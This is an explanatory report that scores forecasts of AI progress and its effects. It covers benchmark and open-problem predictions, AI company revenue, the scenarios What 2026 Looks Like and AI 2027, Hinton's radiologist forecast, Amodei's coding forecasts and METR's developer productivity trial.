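### Famous open problems in mathematics

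The largest error concerned original mathematics. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. The median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one of them.

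The respondents were specialists, but not a sample of the people building the leading models. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. About 10% answered, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at frontier developers are probably under-represented, because their companies publish less and less there.

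In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. But a quarter of them put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration criticising the companies' race to solve such problems. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) introduces the declaration, which nevertheless accepts that AI can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of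 Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and notes that the headline achievement in mid-2025 had been matching the world's best school pupils.

The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected a solution to take almost 30 years, and it took 21 months. A median date leaves half the probability for earlier years, so an early solution doesn't refute it outright, but few respondents can have put much of that probability on 2026. A LEAP member who gave 60% by 2040, spread evenly over the years, would have put only 4% or 5% on a solution by September 2026. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, that would have received a Brier score of about 0.9, close to the worst possible score of 1.

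Private information must have mattered at the end, since the OpenAI staff working on the problem knew much more about its prospects the day before the announcement than any outsider did. A forecast they made a year earlier, when LEAP's members were answering, would be far more useful for comparing insiders with outsiders, but no public record shows whether OpenAI's staff expected the result then.

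### Why the forecasts were too low

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel, has written about why he underestimated AI progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he says nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. He often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, so they were too low when the new trend continued.

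Todd's other mistake was to treat equal point gains on a benchmark as equal progress. If a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 12% after two more years, while doubling every six months gives 64%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but it is often the better guide in the early life of a hard benchmark. Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025.

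One-year forecasts have been more accurate than longer ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%, but the same forecasters underestimated a cybersecurity benchmark result by 20 points. A small error in the assumed growth rate affects a five-year forecast much more than a one-year forecast.

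Forecasting from a trend also requires estimating where it leads. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a close outsider then working at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a forecast based on the computation that companies use to train AI. Cotra measured how fast the available computation was growing and took a weighted average of five plausible guesses for how much a human-level system would need. The forecast arrival date was when the available computation would reach that amount.

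Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI needs ten million times the computation used for GPT-3 in 2020. If effective computation grows tenfold every two years, human-level AI arrives after 14 years, in 2034. If each tenfold increase takes three years, it arrives in 2041. A modest error in the growth rate therefore moves the date by seven years, and an error in the computation required can move it by another seven.

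Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom and seeing that larger scale would drive it. But Cotra's report centred its forecast on the 2050s, which the article considers about 20 years too late. Cotra had already moved the date to 2040 by 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the model's median date from 2053 to 2043. The 20-year figure is a plausible judgement, not a measured error, because it compares Cotra's date with what other forecasters now expect.

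People were also overconfident. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, he found that the ranges for one question, about how well the best AI system would do in a programming contest, were so narrow and scattered that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them. Only about a tenth of the ranges should have missed the result. Respondents were overconfident on every question, whether or not they expected rapid progress.

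### Company leaders

Todd's article also compares groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026, and this comparison is the best case for AI company leaders as forecasters. In his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

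A forecast of six months for an event that takes 18 is off by a factor of three, which doesn't seem slight. LEAP's experts did worse by the same measure, though they underestimated the pace of progress rather than overestimating it. They forecast a FrontierMath score for the end of 2030, about five and a half years ahead, and AI passed it in little more than a year, so they were off by a factor of four or more.

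To support the comparison, Todd cites *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. Its authors estimate on their blog that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it described. They chose which parts of the scenario to measure, and they had written it as the single most likely course of events, not as a median. Even so, it predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately than the expert panels did. Forecasts of company revenue are a separate question, and Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic about them.

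Todd reports that three of his formal LEAP forecasts fell within the ranges he gave and that the two that missed were both much too low. He expected METR's time horizon to reach about six hours by the end of 2026, roughly twice what the panel expected. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". But he belongs to the panel he is judging and is scoring his own forecasts. He also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so a finding that almost everybody was too cautious supports his earlier position. Admitting his errors makes the article more credible, but it isn't a substitute for independent scoring.

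The choice of statements matters even more. Nobody asked company leaders the same fixed questions as everyone else, so the person compiling their public statements decides which to include and how to interpret them. Another collection gives nearly the opposite verdict. The anonymous AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by August 2026 and counted four as wrong:

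- Geoffrey Hinton's expectation that AI would soon replace radiologists,
- a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code by the end of 2025,
- Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025,
- a forecast by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The ledger focuses on the loudest predictions, which are probably more extreme than a leader's typical statement. Its 20% success rate also means little because it is based on only five forecasts, and its authorship is unknown. The ledger's results differ from Todd's partly because it counts a forecast as missed when the deadline passes, whereas Todd allows the event to happen up to a year late.

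AI leaders may be good at predicting how models will do on defined tests but poor at predicting when people will use them, although five cases are too few to establish this. The one successful forecast in the ledger was of a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, a test with a clear pass mark. The four failures were all about either work in ordinary workplaces or AI surpassing every human.

The forecast about code can be hard to score because a share of code can mean lines typed, lines that end up in the final product or lines weighted by importance, and these could differ a lot. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined the forecast at Anthropic, where it was most likely to come true. Amodei had also said that AI would write essentially all code within 12 months. The group's article *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* treats the episode as some evidence that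 he makes overly aggressive predictions, and is more critical of his not admitting the error. It asks Anthropic to publish the share in a document that readers can trust, and to state exactly how it measured it.

Some forecasts are hard to judge even when they have a date. Musk said in 2025 that "digital superintelligence" might come that year and would come the next year for sure, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. He meant an AI smarter than any human at anything, but he named no test for this, so people could disagree about whether it had happened. Another forecast in the collection is easy to check, and it was too optimistic despite rapid progress in AI. A commentator expected AI to score 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, but the best model scored 37.2%.

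Leaders made one correct forecast that few others made. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted AI's advance in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted the advance. But without the rest of Schmidt's record, one bold prediction that came true is weak evidence that he forecasts well.

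Company leaders also influence the events they forecast. OpenAI chose to put thousands of agents on the Navier-Stokes problem, and the 25 medallists complain that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks to beat. An executive who predicts progress on a particular test may be describing a plan. This gives insiders an advantage, because outsiders have to guess what the companies will try next. The advantage will be much smaller for events that depend on customers or governments.

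The 18 months that Todd examined also favour optimists, because AI improved faster than most people expected. The same optimism looked much worse in Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists. Todd's comparison is good evidence that company leaders forecast recent capabilities more accurately than the panels did, but weak evidence that they would notice a slowdown before others.

### Employees

No published study appears to have scored the forecasts of frontier developers' employees as a group. The closest are LEAP, which includes too few of these employees to compare reliably, and the AI Impacts survey, which probably under-represents them.

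*AI #191*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter, reports that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect the company's Claude models to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. thezvi thinks the share should have been over 95%. If he is right, many insiders still expect too little of their own product. The figure can't be scored like the forecasts above because it is the share of people who expect the event, not the probability they give it. A 58% share could come from a staff who are all nearly undecided or from two camps who are each certain. Scoring it would also require somebody to decide which discoveries count before the Nobel committee does.

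An average for employees could hide large differences among them. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training and the same data, working in the same organisations, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. If that is true inside frontier developers, an outsider can learn little from one employee's forecast about what colleagues expect. Any score for the whole group would depend heavily on which employees agreed to answer.

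## Does accuracy about the technology carry over to its effects on the economy and society?

Accuracy about the technology carries over only partly to its effects on the economy and society. Forecasters who came close on AI's benchmark scores for 2025 expected AI companies to earn about half of what they did, and expected three times as much public concern as pollsters found. Well-known researchers and executives have predicted changes in work that came late or have not come yet. The errors run in both directions, so discounting every insider's forecast by the same amount would not correct them.

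### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast how AI would develop that year, and 421 did. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. AI Digest found most of the forecasters through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they already took rapid progress seriously.

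This did not make them too optimistic about benchmarks. Their forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems on which a score of 1 matches a human expert, they expected 1.1 and the best model scored 1.13. They were seven points too high on a test of fixing real software and about 13 points too low on a test of using a computer. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The forecasts on the remaining questions were less accurate.

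| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |
| OpenAI raises its risk rating for cybersecurity | low | 60% chance | yes, to medium |
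| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | medium | 30% chance | yes, to high |
| OpenAI raises its rating for model autonomy | low | 65% chance | yes, to medium |
| OpenAI raises its rating for persuasion | medium | 40% chance | OpenAI dropped the category |

Annualised revenue, also called run rate, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Forecasters may have confused it with revenue for the whole year, which is lower for a fast-growing company. Epoch AI doubts this, because nine of the 33 people who explained their answers clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant full-year revenue.

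A faulty starting figure contributed more to the error. The organisers' baseline of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the December total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The wrong baseline therefore explains roughly two-fifths of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year, which even this unusually optimistic group did not expect. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where people could revise their answers to the same question, 13 forecasters eventually reached $29.9 billion (Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024)).

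Respondents made the opposite kind of error about public concern. Some expected job losses and safety fears to push the figure above 5%. Epoch AI's analysis compares the result to economists' common complaint that technologists overrate the importance of their own technology. The size of the error depends on which months are averaged, since the figure for December 2025 alone is 1%.

The risk questions concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for rating how much its models could contribute to serious harm. On the three questions that resolved, the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. The question on chemical, biological and similar threats accounted for most of the error. Many forecasters argued that models would struggle to devise a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also get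 the higher rating by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done that.

These ratings depend on both what a model can do and what the company decides to announce. Some forecasters thought OpenAI would avoid publishing a higher rating because it would attract scrutiny. OpenAI's staff knew more than any outsider about the test results and the company's willingness to publish them, so insiders should have a large advantage on this question about risk.

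Epoch AI suggests that the group's forecasts were worse outside benchmarks partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. This explains the forecasts of public concern fairly well, since the polling figure had hardly moved and there was no trend to follow. It explains the revenue forecasts less well, because the companies' revenue had been growing for years before growth sped up.

### Revenue in 2026

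Doing well on the survey overall did not prevent the revenue error. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast based on computation, came third of the 421 participants. Cotra reports having been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, which Cotra forecast at $17 billion for the three companies. Cotra raised the forecast to $110 billion for December 2026, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion.

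People in the industry were more cautious. In the *Cerebral Valley conference AI anonymous survey*, more than 300 people at a gathering for AI companies, most of them founders, gave a median forecast of $30 billion for OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate was already above $40 billion in August, and that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of the year.

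By the autumn, revenue had also passed Cotra's middle figure. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) puts OpenAI at about $50 billion in September, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure from a regulatory filing. The two companies' combined total was about $131 billion, without xAI, two months before the date Cotra was forecasting for, though this was still well inside Cotra's range.

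The total is rough because the two companies calculate run rate differently. Business Today reports that investors had applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI's statements and arrived at $70 billion, which was $20 billion too high. Shares in Nvidia and other AI-related companies fell after the correction. Professional investors had misjudged a company's current revenue from its own statements, and forecasting revenue is harder than estimating its current level.

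At least one insider's forecast may have been too high. In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a revenue run rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?*, a review from before April 2026, called this his clearest miss because the best figure at the time was $60 billion. A commenter replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two, with months to go, was not so bad. The prediction's accuracy now depends on whether it covers one company or several. No single AI developer had reached $100 billion by the summer (Anthropic was at $65 billion at the end of July), but Anthropic and OpenAI together passed it by August.

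Anthropic's planning gives a rare look at an insider forecast that guided a company's spending. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why Anthropic didn't spend even more on computing power. He warned that if growth arrived a year late, or was fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). In May he told developers that Anthropic had planned to grow about tenfold in 2026 but was on a pace that could make it 80 times as big (Deccan Herald, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year*).

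The plan turned out to be by far the better forecast. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in ten months, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion at the end of October. Investors missed in the other direction, with forecasts that were too low. After the third quarter they cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026)), which Anthropic had passed by 31 October.

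A spending plan may be more accurate than an interview because a company loses money if its plan is wrong, while an executive faces no such penalty for a bold prediction on stage. If Anthropic buys too little computing power, it can't serve its customers, as happened in the spring, and if it buys too much, it may fail. Its filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. One accurate plan could still be luck, and companies rarely publish the plans that went wrong.

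As You and Bye explain, even people with good data disagree about the next few years because revenue growth can have different causes. If revenue grows because models gain new abilities, it can keep growing for as long as models improve. If it grows because customers are still discovering existing abilities, growth should slow within a few years. Something like this slowdown followed ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. The 2026 surge followed the arrival of much better coding agents in late 2025, and nobody knows how many more such improvements will come.

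### Two scenarios

A scenario makes predictions on many subjects at once, so its accuracy can be compared across them. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. In 2025, after leaving OpenAI, he led a team that wrote *AI 2027* in the same way, by guessing the next year and then continuing from that guess. He told Clara Collier in an interview that a full story is bound to get many details wrong (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*).

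In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an independent grader chose 35 claims about the years 2022 to 2024 and marked 19 right, nine partly right and seven wrong. (The printed totals differ slightly because of an adding error.) Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine claims right for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so some verdicts are open to question. For example, the grader listed Kokotajlo's claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as an error and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

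For the later scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this to about 75%, within the 70% to 90% range that Todd cites. They averaged the February results by category because seven of their 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Counting all 15 equally would have given 75%.

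| Domain | *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) | *AI 2027* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Model abilities | Right on the order of events: chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. Wrong that agents would come from training on games such as Diplomacy | Too high on a programming benchmark (85% by mid-2025, against 74.5%). Time horizons on pace with the intended forecast, behind a faulty published graph |
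| Chips and computing | Close on the largest training run of 2024. Wrong that new factories would ease the chip shortage | Mostly on pace |
| Company finances | Right that by 2023 revenue would repay training costs within about a year | OpenAI's revenue slightly ahead ($20 billion against $18 billion). Its $500 billion valuation came about four months late |
| Use | Right about AI assistants in 2026. Too low on the number of people talking to chatbots | Right that personal assistants would struggle in 2025 while coding agents spread |
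| Competition and geopolitics | Right that the US would restrict chip exports to China, but it did so in 2022, not 2024 | Expected one US company to lead by three to nine months, against about zero to two. Wrong that China would merge its AI effort by mid-2026 |
| Politics and culture | Wrong about a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split by ideology | Expected no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, with one possible exception |

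Kokotajlo accepts most of these marks. In a later reply published by Second Thoughts, an *AI 2027* co-author added that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuation was now about on track. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also notes the Diplomacy and export-control errors, but otherwise describes the 2021 essay as almost entirely right.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (1 December 2026), Cleo Nardo argues that the technical forecasts held up and that the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo says this is because people who predicted AI's abilities well trusted a steady exponential trend, even when it led somewhere that sounded like science fiction, and they have no such trend for predicting how Democrats will come to think about AI risk or whether the US and China will negotiate. Nardo thinks such questions will increasingly decide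 how AI goes.

The table supports this claim less strongly than Nardo's own lists do. Nardo names four political and cultural predictions that the 2021 essay got wrong: a surge of propaganda, an internet split into ideological camps, AI censorship that sorts people into bubbles, and AI that shifts political views. All four follow from the assumption that AI would quickly become a powerful tool of political influence, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single wrong prediction.

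The list of "mostly technical" successes also includes forecasts about business and culture, namely that revenue would repay training costs and that companies would shape what chatbots say about their feelings. Nardo leaves out technical failures, such as the forecasts about chip factories and the role of games. In *AI 2027*, the revenue forecast was more accurate than the forecast for the programming benchmark.

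Some of the political forecasts are also hard to score. Kokotajlo concedes that he "basically missed" with his forecast of a propaganda surge, but he also tells Collier that the amount of propaganda is very uncertain, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish results and the platforms keep their data private. A reader commented that the prediction had in fact come true, through flattering chatbots and recommendation systems. If a forecast can count as right or wrong depending on the definition of propaganda, its failure is weak evidence about the forecaster's judgment.

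A narrower version of Nardo's claim holds. The most accurate forecasts, whatever the domain, extended a measured trend, and the least accurate relied on guesses about how governments, companies or the public would respond to AI. For example, China's AI companies were expected to merge, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Data from earlier years could not have shown whether they would merge.

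### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in physics for research on neural networks, made the best-known failed prediction about AI and work. He counts as an insider because in 2016 he also worked at Google, where he spent more than a decade, according to The New Republic. That year he told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better". *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* gives a longer, slightly paraphrased version in which he allowed that it might take ten years, a period that ended in November 2026.

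The number of active radiologists in the US has instead grown by about 10% over ten years, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business).

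Hinton has given two different explanations for his mistaken forecast about radiologists. In one, he told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). This is a better defense of his forecast than of his advice to stop training radiologists, because hospitals would still have needed trained people for everything other than the images.

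Hinton was more candid in a June 2026 interview with the technology outlet Big Technology. In the transcript, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he calls it a bad prediction for two main reasons. He had overlooked that cheaper scans lead to more scans, and he "didn't know enough about radiologists and what they do". He had based his view of the profession on one former student with a medical degree who didn't much like people and had taken a job that consisted only of reading scans.

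In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans says that Hinton's forecast about reading images was within his expertise but his advice about training doctors was not. Gans admits that he found the argument compelling at the time. He and his co-authors later studied what radiologists do and concluded in a book that at least five roles would remain for people, such as choosing images and overriding the machine. They added that radiologists might not be the ones to fill those roles, which made their claim more careful and harder to prove wrong.

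Even the narrower forecast was too early. Most of the AI tools that Gans describes look for one condition in one type of image, so covering a radiologist's daily work would take dozens of them. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

Good AI tools may not reduce the number of radiologists. Diagnosis takes about a third of radiologists' time. If AI halved that time, the total work per patient would fall by a sixth, and the same staff could handle 20% more patients. Radiology case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so hospitals would still need slightly more radiologists than before. If AI did all the diagnosis, case loads would have to rise by 50% to keep everyone employed, so the number of radiologists could fall.

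Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. He now considers whether demand for a service grows when it gets cheaper. He thinks demand for call centres won't grow, and expects AI to replace everyone who works in them. His interviewer objected that companies using AI for simple queries have let their staff spend longer on difficult ones. Hinton's new forecast uses a better theory than his old one, but he may know as little about call centres as he did about radiology.

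### Code, agents and entry-level jobs

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, an unusually short deadline for a forecast. In the collection *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata marked it false as of September 2025 "in the relevant sense". The AI Forecast Ledger gives the deadline as the end of 2025, three months later than his words imply.

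The compiler of the list proposed counting the code that large technology companies add to their products, because anyone can write a short program that produces endless lines. One reader thought Amodei might have meant all economically useful code, since he had been talking about jobs.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that in one month the staff of an AI company add a million lines to their products and AI writes 85% of them. Programmers elsewhere add 99 million lines, of which AI writes 25%, so AI's overall share is about 26%. Suppose people also use AI to produce 900 million lines of code that nobody keeps. AI's share of all the code written that month is then about 93%. Depending on the share used, someone could truthfully report that the forecast had nearly come true (85%), failed badly (26%) or been too cautious (93%).

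The same reader doubted Redwood Research's assumption that the forecast was most likely to hold at Anthropic. Companies doing routine work with many small variations on old code might rely on AI more than a company building something new. But Anthropic has a strong incentive to use its own product and easy access to it.

Amodei seems to have been right about where programming was going but too early about when it would get there, at least outside his own industry. You and Bye place the leap in coding agents around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, just after his deadline. A forecast of the same share for the end of 2026 would have had a much better chance of being right, especially at AI companies. His error fits Todd's view that company leaders are somewhat too early, but the delay would have been costly for a manager who had planned a year's hiring around the forecast.

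Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, another of the ledger's misses, gave a clear date but did not specify how many agents, doing which jobs, would count. *AI 2027* made separate forecasts for personal assistants, which would struggle to win users in 2025, and coding agents, which would begin to transform programming. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment, judges both forecasts right in its line-by-line section. It notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025, after usage grew more than tenfold in three months. On this evidence, Altman was roughly right about programming and wrong about most other work.

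Amodei also warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei has more recently argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. The warning can hardly be proved wrong when the five years end around 2030, because "could" allows for any outcome. Scoring it would require knowing which jobs count as entry-level, which country he meant, and what probability he gave. If governments or employers respond to the warning, a good outcome in 2030 would not prove it mistaken.

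Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show where the gap between AI's ability and its use lies. In January, Cotra listed ten tasks and gave the easier ones an 80% chance, and the harder ones a 20% chance, of being within AI's reach by December. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra's August check on the forecasts, finds AI far ahead of them in mathematics, with perfect scores at the mathematical olympiad and more than a dozen open research questions settled. Yet Cotra could not find a clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party for 20 guests from start to finish, and judged organising a wedding for 100 to be well out of reach.

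Cotra found the result odd because every part of organizing the party seems easy for a current model. But a real party depends on many small steps going right, even when guests and suppliers reply late or change their minds, and someone has to find it worth the trouble to set the AI up. Mathematicians can check a proof without any of this. Insiders who watch models solve problems with checkable answers may therefore expect too much too soon in work without such answers.

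### Output and employment in 2026

By August 2026, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was roughly a thousandth of the world economy. It had grown by about $75 billion since January, which would add less than a tenth of 1% to world output even if every dollar were extra production. Revenue is an imperfect guide to AI's economic effect, since some of it replaces other spending and some customers gain much more than they pay. Building data centres also adds to measured output. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote that AI would add nothing to economic growth in 2026, and he now thinks he slightly underestimated AI's spread through the economy.

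You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They call the calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast. But it implies that growth must either slow sharply within those years or change the whole economy, so each further year of tripling should shift people's opinions.

The evidence on jobs is more scattered. The technology companies Snap and Block have cited AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people, but a company's stated reason is weak evidence of the actual cause, and investors may prefer that explanation to falling sales. Employment rose in radiology, the occupation that insiders singled out earliest as at risk.

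Economists have tried to separate their views on AI from their views on its effects. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, they asked respondents for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then for a forecast of economic growth in each case.

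If growth would be 2% a year without rapid AI progress, an economist who gives rapid progress a 75% chance and expects it to bring 4% growth has an average forecast of 3.5%. An engineer who gives it a 25% chance but expects 8% growth has the same average forecast, despite disagreeing about both the likelihood of rapid progress and its effect on growth. Conditional forecasts reveal these disagreements and let researchers score the growth forecasts separately once they know which scenario came true.

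The groups differed less than one might expect about how fast AI would progress. AI specialists and the public leaned a little towards rapid progress, and superforecasters towards slow. All groups expected almost no extra growth in the slow scenario and an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year in the moderate one. They expected substantial gains from rapid progress, but only the AI specialists expected growth above 4% a year. Klement suspects that the specialists were partly promoting their own industry. However, only 27 of them came from industry, and they may instead know more about what rapid progress would involve.

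Kokotajlo thinks economists make a basic mistake when they treat growth above 10% a year as absurd because it has never happened. He told Collier that growth was once far slower than it is now and has sped up over the centuries, and that nothing physical rules out such fast growth, since rabbits and grass reproduce in weeks. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, someone who predicted that they would not live through an industrial revolution would have been right. Kokotajlo's argument shows that very fast growth is possible, and Collier's shows that it should start with a low probability, which strong evidence about AI could then raise.

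Recent events have favoured people who expect rapid progress in AI, but don't settle how rapid progress would affect economic growth. An economist who wrongly expected slow progress may still be right that even very capable models would add only a percentage point or two to growth. If AI progress by 2030 counts as rapid and growth is still below 4%, the AI specialists in Karger's survey will have misjudged the economy, even if they understood the technology well.

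## Can people who use AI every day tell how much it helps them?

Many predictions about AI and the economy start from someone's experience of using it. An engineer who feels twice as productive with AI may expect other people's work to change as much, and staff at frontier developers have more of this experience than almost anyone. But in the best-known experiment testing such impressions, experienced programmers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. If people misjudge AI's effect on their own work, which they see in full, their impressions of its effect on the whole economy are even more doubtful. This doubt applies mainly to forecasts based on personal experience, since someone who relies on employment statistics could misjudge AI's effect on their own work and still be right about the economy.

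### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with AI tools that the nonprofit evaluator METR ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had over a million lines of code. When they used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models then available.

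Each programmer listed jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that job. The programmers completed 246 jobs of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

The coin flip spread easy and hard jobs evenly across both groups, apart from chance differences. If the programmers had decided for themselves when to use AI, they would probably have used it on the jobs it suits best, making it look more helpful than it is. Listing the jobs first also kept AI from affecting how output was measured. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished contributions, which can rise because AI writes longer code or because people split one job into several. In METR's trial, the programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when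 they could use AI, but they still took longer.

The table shows the results for a job that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

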